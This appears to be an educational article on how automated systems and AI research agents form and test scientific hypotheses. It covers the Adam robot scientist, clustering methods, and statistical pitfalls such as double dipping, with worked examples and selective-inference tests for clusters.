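# How AI systems generate and test scientific hypotheses, and what checks they need before acting on the results

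## What it means to automate the scientific method

Automating science means trying to have machines do the work of scientists: examining data, proposing an explanation, designing an experiment, running it and judging the result. It began in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from the readings of chemical instruments. A later program, BACON, rediscovered scientific laws by searching for equations that fitted tables of numbers. Both worked on data that people had already collected. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly came in 1990, and from then on machines could also collect new evidence. Many of the newest systems are research agents, usually language models that write code, search the literature and use other software over many steps.

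### The loop

Textbooks describe the scientific method as a loop of five steps. A single baker's yeast gene, YPR060C, can illustrate all five. The growth results in this example come from a university lecture, *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009).

1. **Observe.** Normal yeast grows on a certain basic medium. A strain that lacks YPR060C does not.
2. **Form a hypothesis**, meaning a statement about the world from which a checkable prediction follows. Here: YPR060C codes for the enzyme (a protein that speeds up one chemical reaction) that turns a substance called chorismate into another called prephenate.
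3. **Derive a prediction.** If so, adding prephenate to the medium should rescue the strain, and adding chorismate should make no difference.
4. **Test it.** The strain grows with prephenate and does not grow with chorismate.
5. **Revise.** The hypothesis becomes more credible. A rival, that the gene codes for the enzyme turning chorismate into anthranilate, drops out, because prephenate would not have helped. The next round starts from whatever hypotheses are left.

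Machines now do each of these steps in at least some fields. Pattern-finding software sifts observations, language models propose hypotheses, simulators and logic programs work out predictions, robots run the experiments, and statistical software updates the probability of each hypothesis. King argues that the remaining problem is joining the parts. People still mostly choose the field, the instruments, the permitted actions and the measure of success. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to continue to frame problems, exercise critical judgment and be accountable.

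### Telling an effect from luck

Yeast that either grows or doesn't is easy to judge. Most effects are smaller than that, and chance can imitate them.

Suppose a machine proposes that a nutrient speeds up the growth of a strain. It fills 12 pairs of wells, adds the nutrient to one randomly chosen well in each pair, and finds that the strain grows faster with the nutrient in 10 of the 12 pairs. A test tries to reject the null hypothesis, which is the statement that the effect in question is absent. If the null hypothesis is true here, each pair is equivalent to a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 equally likely outcomes, and 79 of them correspond to faster growth with the nutrient in at least 10 pairs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so here it is 79/4,096, or about 0.019.

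Many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. With 12 pairs, this takes at least ten wins, because nine would give a p-value of 0.073. Declaring an effect that does not exist is called a false positive, or type I error. This rule produces false positives in about 1.9% of experiments on nutrients that have no effect.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, and an experiment with low power may reveal very little even if a robot runs it flawlessly. If the nutrient wins in 80% of pairs, an experiment with 12 pairs reaches the ten-win threshold only 56% of the time. With 24 pairs, the threshold is 17 wins and the power rises to 91%.

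A p-value of 0.019 is calculated by assuming that the nutrient is useless, so it doesn't mean there is a 1.9% chance that the nutrient is useless. A small p-value also doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which matters a good deal for the robot described below.

### Why finding and testing must stay apart

This calculation assumes that the machine chose the nutrient before it examined the wells. If it instead screens 40 nutrients, with 12 pairs of wells for each, and none of them has any effect, there is a 54% chance that at least one will reach ten wins. If the machine then reports that nutrient as though it had been chosen in advance, the p-value will still be 0.019 or lower, but it will be meaningless.

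This is double dipping, which means using the same data to form and test a hypothesis as if the hypothesis had been fixed beforehand. The remedy is to run 12 new pairs with only the winning nutrient, so that a useless nutrient has the intended 1.9% chance of passing. When new experiments are too expensive, the system can instead test the hypothesis on held-out data, which it keeps unseen until the hypothesis and the analysis are fixed. Either way, data reserved for the test cannot help with the search.

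People double dip too, but a machine that produces thousands of hypotheses can do it far more often. King therefore wants to separate generating hypotheses from accepting them. One part of the system would propose them freely, and independent parts would check them for novelty and consistency, derive predictions, and reject any that no experiment could distinguish. He also warns that a system can invalidate an ordinary statistical test if it keeps inspecting its results, switches the outcome it measures, or stops when it gets the desired answer. It therefore has to record every change to the experiment and use statistics that allow for such changes.

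### Adam

Adam, a laboratory robot that King's team built in Aberystwyth, Wales, is the best-documented early case of a machine carrying out the full cycle of forming and testing hypotheses. Its forerunner had to rediscover what biologists already knew about which job each yeast gene does in the pathway that makes three amino acids.

The forerunner used a logical model of that pathway, a network with substances as nodes and enzymes as links. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes two ways of reasoning with it. Deduction predicts that a strain will grow if, and only if, a path leads from the substances in its medium to all three amino acids. Abduction works backwards from a result. If a strain fails to grow, a link must be missing, and the deleted gene presumably supplied it.

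Choosing experiments was the harder part. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight genes and nine substances that could be added singly or in pairs. Running all 360 possible experiments would take more than 180 days. The cheapest substance had a relative cost of 10 and the most expensive 9,375. For each candidate experiment, the software added its cost to the estimated cost of everything still needed afterwards.

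In an invented example of the rule, four equally likely hypotheses remain and a typical further experiment costs 100. Experiment A costs 53 and would split the four into two pairs. One more experiment would then identify the right hypothesis, so the estimated total is 53 + 100 = 153. Experiment B costs 10 but would only separate one hypothesis from the other three. There is a one in four chance that no further experiments are needed, and otherwise the rule allows for two more. That averages 1.5 further experiments, so the estimated total is 10 + 150 = 160. The software picks A because its estimated total is lower, even though A itself costs more than five times as much as B.

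*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), the team's report in *Nature*, found that the robot's strategy cut costs threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. The news site Hayadan reported accuracies of 79.5% for the robot, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists tried the same task, and the best of them did about as well as the robot. Technicians still had to carry the plates to and from the incubators, and for five of the eight genes, experiments with the available substances could not narrow the answer to a single enzyme.

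Adam, which the team commissioned at the end of 2005, removed most of the manual work and looked for facts missing from its database, namely the genes for "locally orphan" enzymes. These enzymes were known to exist in yeast, but nobody had identified their genes. Adam's model covered roughly 1,200 genes and 800 substances, too many for the purely logical method of forming hypotheses, so the team replaced that method with a search through gene databases. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the steps. The software listed the enzymes in the model that had no gene, looked up genes for the same class of enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis. For one enzyme in the production of lysine, the database held a single gene, from the rat, and the search found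 three similar sequences in yeast, giving three hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis, Adam searched its model for nutrients within two reactions of the enzyme and checked which were in stock. If the hypothesis was right, such a nutrient would affect the growth of the strain without the gene differently from that of normal yeast. According to the *Supporting Online Material* to the team's 2009 study, each plate held both strains, with and without the nutrient, in 24 wells per combination. Adam arranged the wells in Latin squares, a layout that spreads every combination evenly over the plate, so that a warm corner could not favour one of them. Software then tried to tell the two strains apart by their response to the nutrient. The p-value was the estimated probability of telling them apart at least as well after shuffling the labels on the wells.

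This design avoided double dipping almost by accident: the hypotheses came from sequence databases and the tests from freshly grown yeast.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 18 of the hypotheses had p-values below 0.05. Five of those 18 already had good support in the literature, and one was probably wrong. Sparkes and colleagues count the other 12 as confirmed new findings.

People then checked the results by hand. For the lysine enzyme, they purified the proteins that the three candidate genes code for and measured their activity directly, which supported all three hypotheses. They also built strains lacking two of the genes, and these behaved consistently with Adam's conclusions, although the *Supporting Online Material* says only "probably" for one of the three. A literature search found that six of the 20 hypotheses were already known. Adam had treated those enzymes as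 orphans because its database was incomplete. The team used these six as positive controls, cases where the right answer is already known, and Adam got five of them right. The sixth came out at 0.14, a real effect that the test missed. Yeast has a near-copy of that gene, which may hide its loss.

The probable error is more instructive. Adam concluded that a gene called BCY1 codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The evidence looked superb: all 11 nutrients that should have affected the strain did affect it, with a p-value below 0.0001. But BCY1 was already known to code for part of a protein that regulates other enzymes, and losing a regulator could disturb growth in just this way. Adam's model had no regulation in it, so the software could not have formed the rival explanation, let alone tested it. More wells would only have made the p-value smaller.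 (The gene may do both jobs; the question was still open when the team wrote.)

Adam also had more human help than the phrase "robot scientist" suggests. Two biologists at the University of Cambridge helped build the metabolic model, designed the basic format of the experiments, and later worked out why human scientists had missed these genes.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales for how much a machine does alone. For judging its findings, three degrees are enough.

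A **tool used by a person** does one limited task, such as a literature search or a data analysis, and the person decides what to ask and what the answer means. Such tools are at levels 0 and 1 on King's scale, which goes up to 5.

An **agent checked at set points** carries out a chain of steps but stops for sign-off, meaning it must wait until a named person approves the next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes a similar category, "human-verified, AI-executed" work, and places The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, in it. The paper finds that this category and plain AI assistance still dominated in May 2026.

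In a **closed loop**, the system uses the result of one experiment to choose the next hypothesis or experiment, without a person deciding. Adam is a closed-loop system at about King's level 3, because people fixed the question and the available actions in advance.

The same software can run at different degrees of automation. SAGA, the system in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), has a co-pilot mode in which scientists approve or revise each new objective and each analysis, a semi-pilot mode in which they review only the analysis, and an autopilot mode with no human step. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) classifies a system by the outermost loop it can reliably complete without a mandatory human decision. By this measure, an agent that refines drug candidates in simulation on its own but needs a chemist's permission to synthesize one is autonomous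 only in computation.

None of these scales measures whether the findings are right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, most of them for computational work, and classed nine as closed loops. In seven of these, the loop was only mechanical re-running. In the eighth, the developers claimed validation, but no outsider had checked it. The ninth was the only one with an externally validated check in its loop, and it predates today's language-model agents.

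Some checks can be built into the loop, and others need a person. In formal mathematics, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, so nobody needs to trust the machine that wrote the proof. Adam's replicate wells, balanced plates and p-values were also automatic, but the BCY1 result passed all of these checks despite having a problem. To find it, people had to read papers about a kind of biology that the model left out.

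## Finding candidate hypotheses by clustering unlabelled data

Adam derived its hypotheses from a model of yeast metabolism that people had built for it. Often researchers have no such model, only a table of measurements, such as blood tests from a few thousand patients or the activity of every gene in a few thousand cells. Clustering, which groups unlabelled observations by similarity, can suggest hypotheses from such a table. For example, if patients who share a diagnosis fall into two groups, they may have two different diseases. A group of cells that matches no known type may be a new one.

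A grouping becomes a hypothesis once somebody derives a prediction from it. If two groups of patients have different diseases, for instance, a drug that helps one group may not help the other.

### k-means by hand

The most familiar method, k-means, divides the observations into K clusters, where the user chooses K in advance. Each cluster has a centroid, which is the average position of its members. The method looks for the clusters that minimise

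W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − mₖ‖²

where mₖ is the centroid of cluster k and the inner sum runs over the observations xᵢ in that cluster. In words: take each observation's distance from its own centroid, square it, and add up the squares.

Trying every possible grouping would take too long for all but tiny data sets, so most software takes a shortcut. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, describe the usual one, Lloyd's algorithm:

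1. Pick K observations at random as the first centroids.
2. Assign every observation to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the observations assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no observation changes cluster.

Here are six invented patients.

| Patient | Weight lost (kg) | Length of illness (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 1 |
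| E | 9 | 4 |
| F | 8 | 4 |

Let K be 2, and suppose the random draw picks A and B, which is a poor start because they are close together. C is slightly nearer to A (squared distance 9, against 10 to B), and D, E and F are nearer to B. The clusters are {A, C} and {B, D, E, F}. Their centroids move to (1, 2.5) and (6.75, 2.5), and W is 44.25.

B is now much nearer to the first centroid (3.25 against 24.8), so it switches to the first cluster. The centroids move to (1.33, 2) and (8.33, 3), and W drops to 13.3. No other patient switches, so the algorithm stops with the clusters {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. The candidate hypothesis is that patients who lose a lot of weight have a different disease from those who lose little.

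K-means always stops, but sometimes at a grouping that doesn't have the lowest possible W. Suppose the data are four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 3 high. If the first centroids are the two left-hand corners, k-means groups the top two points together and the bottom two together, then stops with W = 16. Grouping the left two together and the right two together would give W = 9. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest W.

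### Other ideas of what a group is

K-means assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre, so it works best on compact, roundish groups of similar width. It can easily cut a long, thin group in half.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each observation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. In single linkage, the distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members. With the six patients, A joins B and E joins F at a distance of 1, C and D join those pairs at 3, and the two resulting clusters merge at 6. The output is a tree, which the user cuts at some height to get the groups. Any cut between 3 and 6 gives the same two groups as k-means. Single linkage assumes that a chain of close neighbours holds a group together, so it can follow a curved shape, but a few stray points between two real groups will join them. Complete linkage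 uses the distance between the farthest members instead and tends to produce compact groups.

A mixture model assumes that each group produces its observations from a probability distribution, often a bell curve for each feature. The probability of an observation x is

p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x)

where πⱼ is the share of observations that come from group j and pⱼ is that group's distribution. The fitting resembles k-means, except that observations belong to groups by degrees. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell curves centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. An observation at 1.5 then has an 88% probability of belonging to the first. The software computes these probabilities, re-estimates the curves from the weighted observations, and repeats. If the true groups are lopsided, a bell-curve model may need two or three curves to describe one of them, and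 the user may take each curve for a discovery.

Density-based clustering treats a group as a crowded region with emptier space around it. In DBSCAN, the best-known version, the user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. The software then links observations in crowded spots that lie within the radius of one another, and counts the rest as noise. Requiring two neighbours within a radius of 3.5 for each of the six patients gives the same two groups as before. At a radius of 2 all six are noise, and at 6.5 they form a single group. The method can find irregularly shaped groups but does badly when one real group is much denser than another.

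### Five choices

Most of what determines the clusters happens before the algorithm runs.

The user first chooses the **features**. AutoClass, an early mixture-model program that a team at NASA's Ames Research Center completed in 1987, sorted 5,425 infrared spectra from the IRAS satellite. A spectrum records how bright an object is at each wavelength. *The 11 Micron Emissions of Carbon Stars* (Goebel, Cheeseman and Gerbault, 1995) used the program to divide 718 probable carbon stars into 12 classes. The paper left each star's overall glow in the data, so the star's temperature helped determine its class. The astronomer Papoular had subtracted the glow first and found three types in what remained. One of these has no counterpart among the 12 classes, although the two studies also started from different sets of stars.

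Then comes **scaling**. Record the six patients' illnesses in days instead of weeks, and the sums change as follows.

| Grouping | W with weeks | W with days |
|---|---|---|
| By weight lost: {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} | 13.3 | 589.3 |
| By length of illness: {A, B, D} and {C, E, F} | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Starting from A and B as before, k-means now ends with the second grouping. The patients are the same, but the hypothesis is now about acute and lingering illness. Many analysts divide each feature by its standard deviation by default, which makes the units irrelevant. Here that leaves the two groupings within 2% of each other, so it doesn't clearly favour either one.

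Scaling can also damage real data. Cheeseman and Stutz, in *Bayesian Classification (AutoClass)*, recall that their first results on the IRAS spectra were poor because somebody had scaled every spectrum to the same peak height, so noise at the peak distorted all the other readings in that spectrum. Scaling the spectra to equal area solved the problem.

The third choice is the **distance**. Suppose three genes have activity levels of (1, 2, 3) in one cell, (3, 2, 1) in a second and (10, 20, 30) in a third. The first cell is close to the second in straight-line distance (2.8) and far from the third (33.7). Correlation compares only the pattern of ups and downs, so by that measure the first and third cells are identical and the second is their opposite. A biologist should decide whether total activity matters.

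The clustering method should depend on what the user expects a group to look like. For example, a mixture model suits a disease that shifts several blood test results by a typical amount, while single linkage or a density method suits stars spread along a curved stream.

The last choice is the **number of clusters**, K. We can't choose it by minimising W, because the best W keeps falling as K rises. For the six patients (in weeks), it falls from 88.3 with one cluster to 13.3 with two, 7.2 with three, and zero when every patient is a cluster. There are three common ways to choose K.

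- The *gap statistic* compares the fall in W with the fall on artificial data that has no groups. This matters because the fall can be large even then: with points spread evenly along a line, two clusters cut W to a quarter and three cut it to a ninth. The gap for each K is the average logarithm of W on the artificial data minus the logarithm of W on the real data. The usual rule takes the smallest K whose gap is at least as large as the next one's, less an allowance for simulation error.
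- The *silhouette* scores each observation as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. For patient A, a is 2 and b is 7.7, so the score is 0.74. The average over all six patients is 0.67 with two clusters, about 0.55 with three and 0.45 with four. The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so it can never return the answer that there are no groups.
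- *Model likelihood*, the probability that a mixture model gives to the data, also tends to improve with every extra cluster, so it needs a penalty. AutoClass averages the likelihood over all the parameter values that a model allows, and this marks down models with classes they don't need. Given random data from a single distribution, it found one class, as Denning (1989), in *Bayesian Learning*, reports.

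None of these scores can make up for a bad choice made earlier, such as the choice of units. The change from measuring illness in weeks to measuring it in days is alone enough to switch the grouping from weight loss to length of illness and raise the average silhouette from 0.67 to 0.77.

### Kleinberg's theorem

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proves that there is a limit to how far a better algorithm could make these choices by itself. The theorem sets three conditions for any rule that groups two or more observations based on the distances between them.

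- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow, the groups stay the same.

Each condition sounds harmless, but no clustering rule satisfies all three. Richness requires that the rule put each observation in its own group for some set of distances, P, and put them all in one group for some other set, Q. If we multiply Q by a number large enough that every distance in it exceeds the corresponding distance in P, scale invariance requires that the rule still return one group. But the enlarged Q is also P with the distances between groups stretched, so consistency requires that the rule still put each observation in its own group, which is a contradiction.

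Single linkage can satisfy any two of the three conditions, depending on its stopping rule. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. A system that clusters data unattended therefore violates at least one condition, and whoever builds it should know which.

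The theorem concerns how a clustering rule behaves across all possible sets of distances, so it doesn't prove that clusters are arbitrary, as people sometimes claim. A particular data set may contain groups so distinct that every sensible method finds them. Consistency is also a debatable requirement. If the members of one group move into two tight clumps, so that all the distances within the group shrink, a consistent rule must still keep them as one group, though most people would want to split it.

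### The pulmonary ionocyte

In 2018 two teams were separately cataloguing the cells that line the airways. Jayaraj Rajagopal of Massachusetts General Hospital and Aviv Regev of the Broad Institute led one team, and Allon Klein of Harvard Medical School and Aron Jaffe of the drug company Novartis led the other, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Cystic fibrosis clues found in newly identified cell type* (2018). Both teams used single-cell sequencing, which counts the transcripts (working copies of genes) in one cell at a time. The resulting data contain thousands of features for each cell but no labels.

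*A revised airway epithelial hierarchy includes CFTR-expressing ionocytes* (Montoro, Haber and colleagues, 2018) describes the first team's work. Software divided 7,193 cells from mouse windpipes into seven clusters, which the researchers then labelled by looking for genes that mark known cell types. Six clusters matched known airway cell types. The seventh did not, but its active genes resembled those of ionocytes, which regulate salt in the skin of frogs and zebrafish. The sequencing data came only from mice, so recognising this resemblance depended on people who knew the research on frogs and fish. That research also suggested what to test, because relatives of a gene called Foxi1 give ionocytes their identity in those animals.

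The cluster became famous because of another gene, CFTR, which causes cystic fibrosis when faulty. In the mouse data, the ionocytes held 54.4% of CFTR transcripts, although they made up only 0.42% of the cells. Biologists had long assumed that the gene was active at low levels in ciliated cells, a common type in the airway, but these held only 1.5% of the transcripts.

The team then moved from clustering to experiments. In mice engineered so that cells with active Foxi1 glow green, they could see the ionocytes in place, roughly a thousand per windpipe. They isolated some and measured CFTR transcripts with a different technique, finding 192 times the level in ciliated cells. They also found the same type of cell in human airways. Finally, in tissue grown from mice without Foxi1, CFTR activity fell by 88% and the mucus thickened, as it does in animals with cystic fibrosis.

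One unexpected result was that the flow of chloride through CFTR increased in this tissue, when it should have dropped. Montoro and colleagues noted that mice with faulty CFTR compensate similarly. Ferrets resemble people more closely in this respect, and removing the gene from them had the expected effect, cutting their chloride current by 69%, according to the review *Functional Consequences of CFTR Interactions in Cystic Fibrosis*.

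Later studies have repeatedly confirmed that the cell exists, but the cluster gave only a hint of its function, which is less clear. *Next Decade Research in Asthma*, a 2025 review, says that more sensitive methods have traced most CFTR activity in human airways to secretory cells, which are far more numerous, though ionocytes still have the most per cell. *Mucins and CFTR* describes an experiment in which human airway cultures secreted chloride just as well without ionocytes. Another team tested whether ionocytes secrete chloride and reported that they absorb it, in *CFTR-rich ionocytes mediate chloride absorption across airway epithelia*.

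### Three claims a cluster can suggest

The most basic claim is that a group exists, meaning that the observations do separate and the algorithm hasn't merely divided a continuum. If k-means is set to find two clusters in adult heights, it will return the tall and the short. Testing whether these clusters differ in height would be pointless, because the algorithm made them differ. This is called double dipping, and Chen and Witten show that it inflates the rate of false positives. A proper test checks whether the separation is greater than the same procedure would produce from data without groups, and whether the group appears again in new data. There was good evidence of this kind for the ionocyte, because a second team found it independently.

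A cluster may also suggest that its members differ from other cases in a property the algorithm never used, which researchers can test by measuring that property. AutoClass split 297 stars with strong signs of silicate dust into groups of 171 and 126, whose spectra peaked at slightly different wavelengths. The program had no information about the stars' positions, but when astronomers plotted them on a map of the sky, the smaller group was concentrated towards the plane of the galaxy, as Denning describes. That is good evidence that the split is informative, but it can't by itself establish two separate kinds of star. Dividing a continuous range in two can also produce groups that differ in other properties, just as tall people have bigger feet than short people even though height varies continuously.

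The most ambitious claim is that the group has a distinct cause. Where possible, researchers test this by changing the suspected cause and seeing what happens, as the airway team did when they removed Foxi1. Astronomers can't do that to a star, so they rely on independent evidence and on ruling out rival explanations. Goebel and colleagues compared the average spectra of their carbon-star classes with laboratory measurements of dust. One of the hotter classes matched silicon carbide, and the coolest matched a form of carbon that contains hydrogen.

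Rival explanations for a cluster are often mundane. When Cheeseman and Stutz ran AutoClass on stretches of human DNA, many of the tightest classes were near-identical copies of the same sequence, which biologists already knew about. In the IRAS data, some classes of star were too bright at the blue end of the spectrum, and no plausible physics could explain it. After a long search, the team found that the satellite's operators had switched to a much cooler reference star during the mission and nobody had updated the software.

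## Checking that a cluster is real

Suppose software has sorted patients into two clusters by their blood test results, and we want to know whether the two groups are real. An ordinary significance test comparing the clusters' average results is pointless, because those same results were used to form the clusters. The test will nearly always find a difference, even if there are no real groups.

### Why an ordinary test fails

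Suppose 100 random draws come from a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they contain no real groups. K-means with one feature and K = 2 will still split them roughly at the middle.

The upper 50 draws average about 0.8 and the lower 50 about −0.8, so the halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. Each half is also narrower than the whole curve, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which is the typical size of difference that chance would produce. Here that gives

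t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

If the split into halves were random, t would lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A t of 13 corresponds to a p-value below 10⁻²².

The arithmetic is correct, but randomly formed halves are the wrong comparison. If we repeatedly take 100 new draws from the same curve and split them at the middle, t is nearly always between 11 and 16. A value of 13 is therefore unremarkable, and only values above about 15 are in the top 5%. More data makes the false result look even stronger. With 10,000 draws, t is about 132.

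Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed the effect of this double dipping by simulating 2,000 data sets, each with 100 observations of two features, all drawn from one bell curve. They divided each data set into three clusters, picked two at random and compared their averages with an ordinary test. About 5% of the p-values should have fallen below 0.05, but far more did. In similar simulations, Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, found that an ordinary test gave false positives in 85% to 100% of cases where there was no difference.

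Standard software makes this mistake easy. Seurat, a popular package for analysing single-cell data, can test which genes differ between clusters. Chen and Witten point out that it comes with a warning to treat the p-values cautiously, because the same genes were used to form the clusters. A research agent can run the test and get the p-values without reading the warning.

### Why splitting the data may not help

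Clustering half of the patients and running the test on the other half usually doesn't prevent double dipping, even though held-out data normally do. The second half have no cluster labels yet, so researchers usually put each of these patients in the cluster that their own blood tests most resemble, which sorts them by the same numbers that are being tested.

If we cluster 50 of the 100 draws from the bell curve, the boundary comes out near 0. If we then assign each of the other 50 draws to one side of that boundary, the t statistic for the difference between the two sides is about 9, even though all the draws come from the same bell curve and none of these 50 took part in the clustering.

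Gao and colleagues tried splitting the data on another 2,000 data sets without groups. They labelled each observation in the test half by its three nearest neighbours in the training half, and the ordinary test still gave far too many false positives. Chen and Witten got the same result with k-means. Splitting works only if the labels of the test observations come from different measurements than the ones being tested.

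### A p-value that allows for the clustering

Gao and colleagues solve this by keeping all the data and changing the comparison. They consider only data sets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters even though the clusters' true averages are equal. The p-value is the share of those data sets in which the observed averages are at least as far apart as in the real data. Statisticians call this selective inference because it accounts for using the data to choose the hypothesis.

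The calculation has five steps.

1. Cluster the data, take two of the clusters, and measure the distance between their averages.
2. Hold everything else fixed. This includes the arrangement of points inside each cluster, the combined average of the two clusters, all observations outside them, and the direction of the line that joins their averages.
3. Slide the two clusters along that line, pushing them together or pulling them apart, and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
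4. Take the probability distribution that the distance would have for two groups fixed in advance with equal true averages. Cut out all the distances at which the clusters disappeared in step 3, and rescale the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The result is a truncated distribution.
5. The p-value is the share of the truncated distribution that lies at or beyond the observed distance.

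Step 2 is necessary because the distribution would otherwise depend on unknown true averages. Fixing the direction of the line as well leaves only one number free to vary, which makes the calculation manageable. In step 3, formulas give the exact surviving distances for most kinds of hierarchical clustering, so the software doesn't have to test distances one at a time.

Suppose two clusters have ten members each, measured on two features whose random variation has a standard deviation of 1. If the groups had been fixed in advance and had the same true mean, the probability of their observed means being at least d apart would be exp(−d²/0.4). The observed distance is 2, so an ordinary test gives a p-value of exp(−10), or about 0.00005.

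Suppose that the clusters survive only at distances of 1.8 or more. Then the conditional p-value is

p = exp(−2²/0.4) / exp(−1.8²/0.4) ≈ 0.15

The averages are far apart, but the algorithm could find these clusters only if the averages were at least 1.8 apart. If it could still find them with the averages as little as 1 apart, the p-value would be about 0.0006, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

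Gao and colleagues tried the method on real immune cells. They first divided 600 cells of a single type, memory T cells, into three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the conditional test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. They then clustered a mixture of 200 cells from each of three types. The clusters matched the types almost exactly, and the conditional p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

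### What the method assumes and what it costs

The method assumes that each observation varies around its true average according to a bell curve, and that we know the standard deviation, which in practice we have to estimate. If the true standard deviation in the invented case were 1.5 instead of 1, the last p-value would be 0.04, not 0.0006. Overestimating the standard deviation is safer, because with enough data it keeps false positives under control, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

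The test also loses power when moving the clusters slightly closer together would change how the algorithm groups the data. Gao and colleagues divided 107 female penguins into five clusters by bill and flipper length, using 58 penguins from another year to estimate the variation. For two clusters of the same species, the ordinary p-value was 0.004 and the conditional p-value was 0.59, so the conditional test avoided a false positive. For clusters from different species, the conditional p-value was tiny for two pairs, but it was 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three others, although the gaps were easy to see on a plot. A large conditional p-value is therefore poor evidence that two clusters belong together.

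### k-means, single features and unknown covariance

K-means is harder to handle because many different sequences of cluster assignments can lead to the same final clusters, possibly too many to list. Chen and Witten therefore count only the data sets in which every observation is in the same cluster as in the real data at every iteration. This keeps the p-value valid and makes it quick to compute, but the extra restriction reduces the test's power further.

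Researchers often want to know which features separate two clusters. In *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, Chen and Gao (2023) simulated two real groups that differed in only two of ten correlated features. Over 1,500 data sets, an ordinary test gave far too many small p-values for the features that did not differ. Chen and Gao's own test shifts the clusters along one feature, moves the correlated features in proportion, and calculates the p-value from a truncated normal distribution.

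Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, developed a similar test and found that it has little power when a third cluster lies between the two being compared, even if those two are far apart. This is because it is almost impossible to push the two together without changing the clusters. To fix this, they test each neighbouring pair of clusters from one to the other and combine the p-values. They also propose a separate test of whether the feature's distribution has more than one peak.

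The most recent advance concerns the covariance, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Chen and Gao (2026) show that estimates of it from the clustered data can be too low or too high. K-means makes clusters as tight as it can, so the variation inside them gives too low an estimate. With that estimate, the k-means test had a false positive rate of 16.1% instead of the intended 5%. If there are real groups, the variation across the whole data set gives too high an estimate because it includes the gaps between them. In one simulation, using that estimate cut the test's power to 18%, compared with 78% with the true covariance.

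The new test needs no estimate. It randomly rearranges the observations in the two clusters while keeping their overall average and covariance the same. It reruns the clustering after each rearrangement and keeps only the rearrangements that return the same two clusters. The p-value is the share of these in which the clusters are at least as well separated, relative to their internal spread, as in the real data. In the same simulation, the test had a power of 99% and a false positive rate of 5.7%. It outperformed the k-means test that used the true covariance, because it has to reproduce only the final clusters and not every iteration. With 200 observations, each p-value takes a few seconds to compute.

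Chen and Gao also applied the new test to gene activity in 72 samples from leukaemia patients. K-means found three clusters, one almost entirely acute myeloid leukaemia and the other two mostly a B-cell form of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. The new test found significant differences between the myeloid cluster and each of the others (p = 0.005 and 0.015), but no significant difference between the two B-cell clusters (p = 0.32). The ordinary test found significant differences between all three pairs, and the k-means test with the overestimated covariance found none.

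The new test still has limits that matter for an unattended system:

- Its null hypothesis is stricter: all the observations in both clusters share one true average. A small p-value could therefore also come from differences inside one cluster.
- It still assumes bell curves. When the data had more extreme values than a bell curve produces, the test gave too many false positives after hierarchical clustering, though not after k-means.
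- The system must choose the pair of clusters in advance or test every pair. If it tests only the pair that looks most separated, it is double dipping again.

### Other ways to check

Data thinning splits each measurement into two independent parts instead of splitting the patients into two sets. To thin a measurement x from a bell curve, we generate a random number z with the same standard deviation as the variation in x. Then x + z and x − z are independent. We can cluster on the first part and test on the second, so every patient has a label that is independent of the chance variation in the test data. With the 100 draws, this brings t back to between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Data thinning works with any clustering algorithm and only has to run it once, so it suits slow or complicated ones.

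However, thinning requires a good model of the variation. If we wrongly give z half the correct standard deviation, the two parts have a correlation of 0.6 and t rises to about 5.5. Chen and Gao report that other researchers have proved there is no way to split a single observation with several features like this when the covariance is unknown. Thinning is easier with counts that follow the Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events, because we can assign each counted item to one part or the other by coin toss, without guessing a standard deviation. Thinning also adds noise, so weak groups may disappear before the test.

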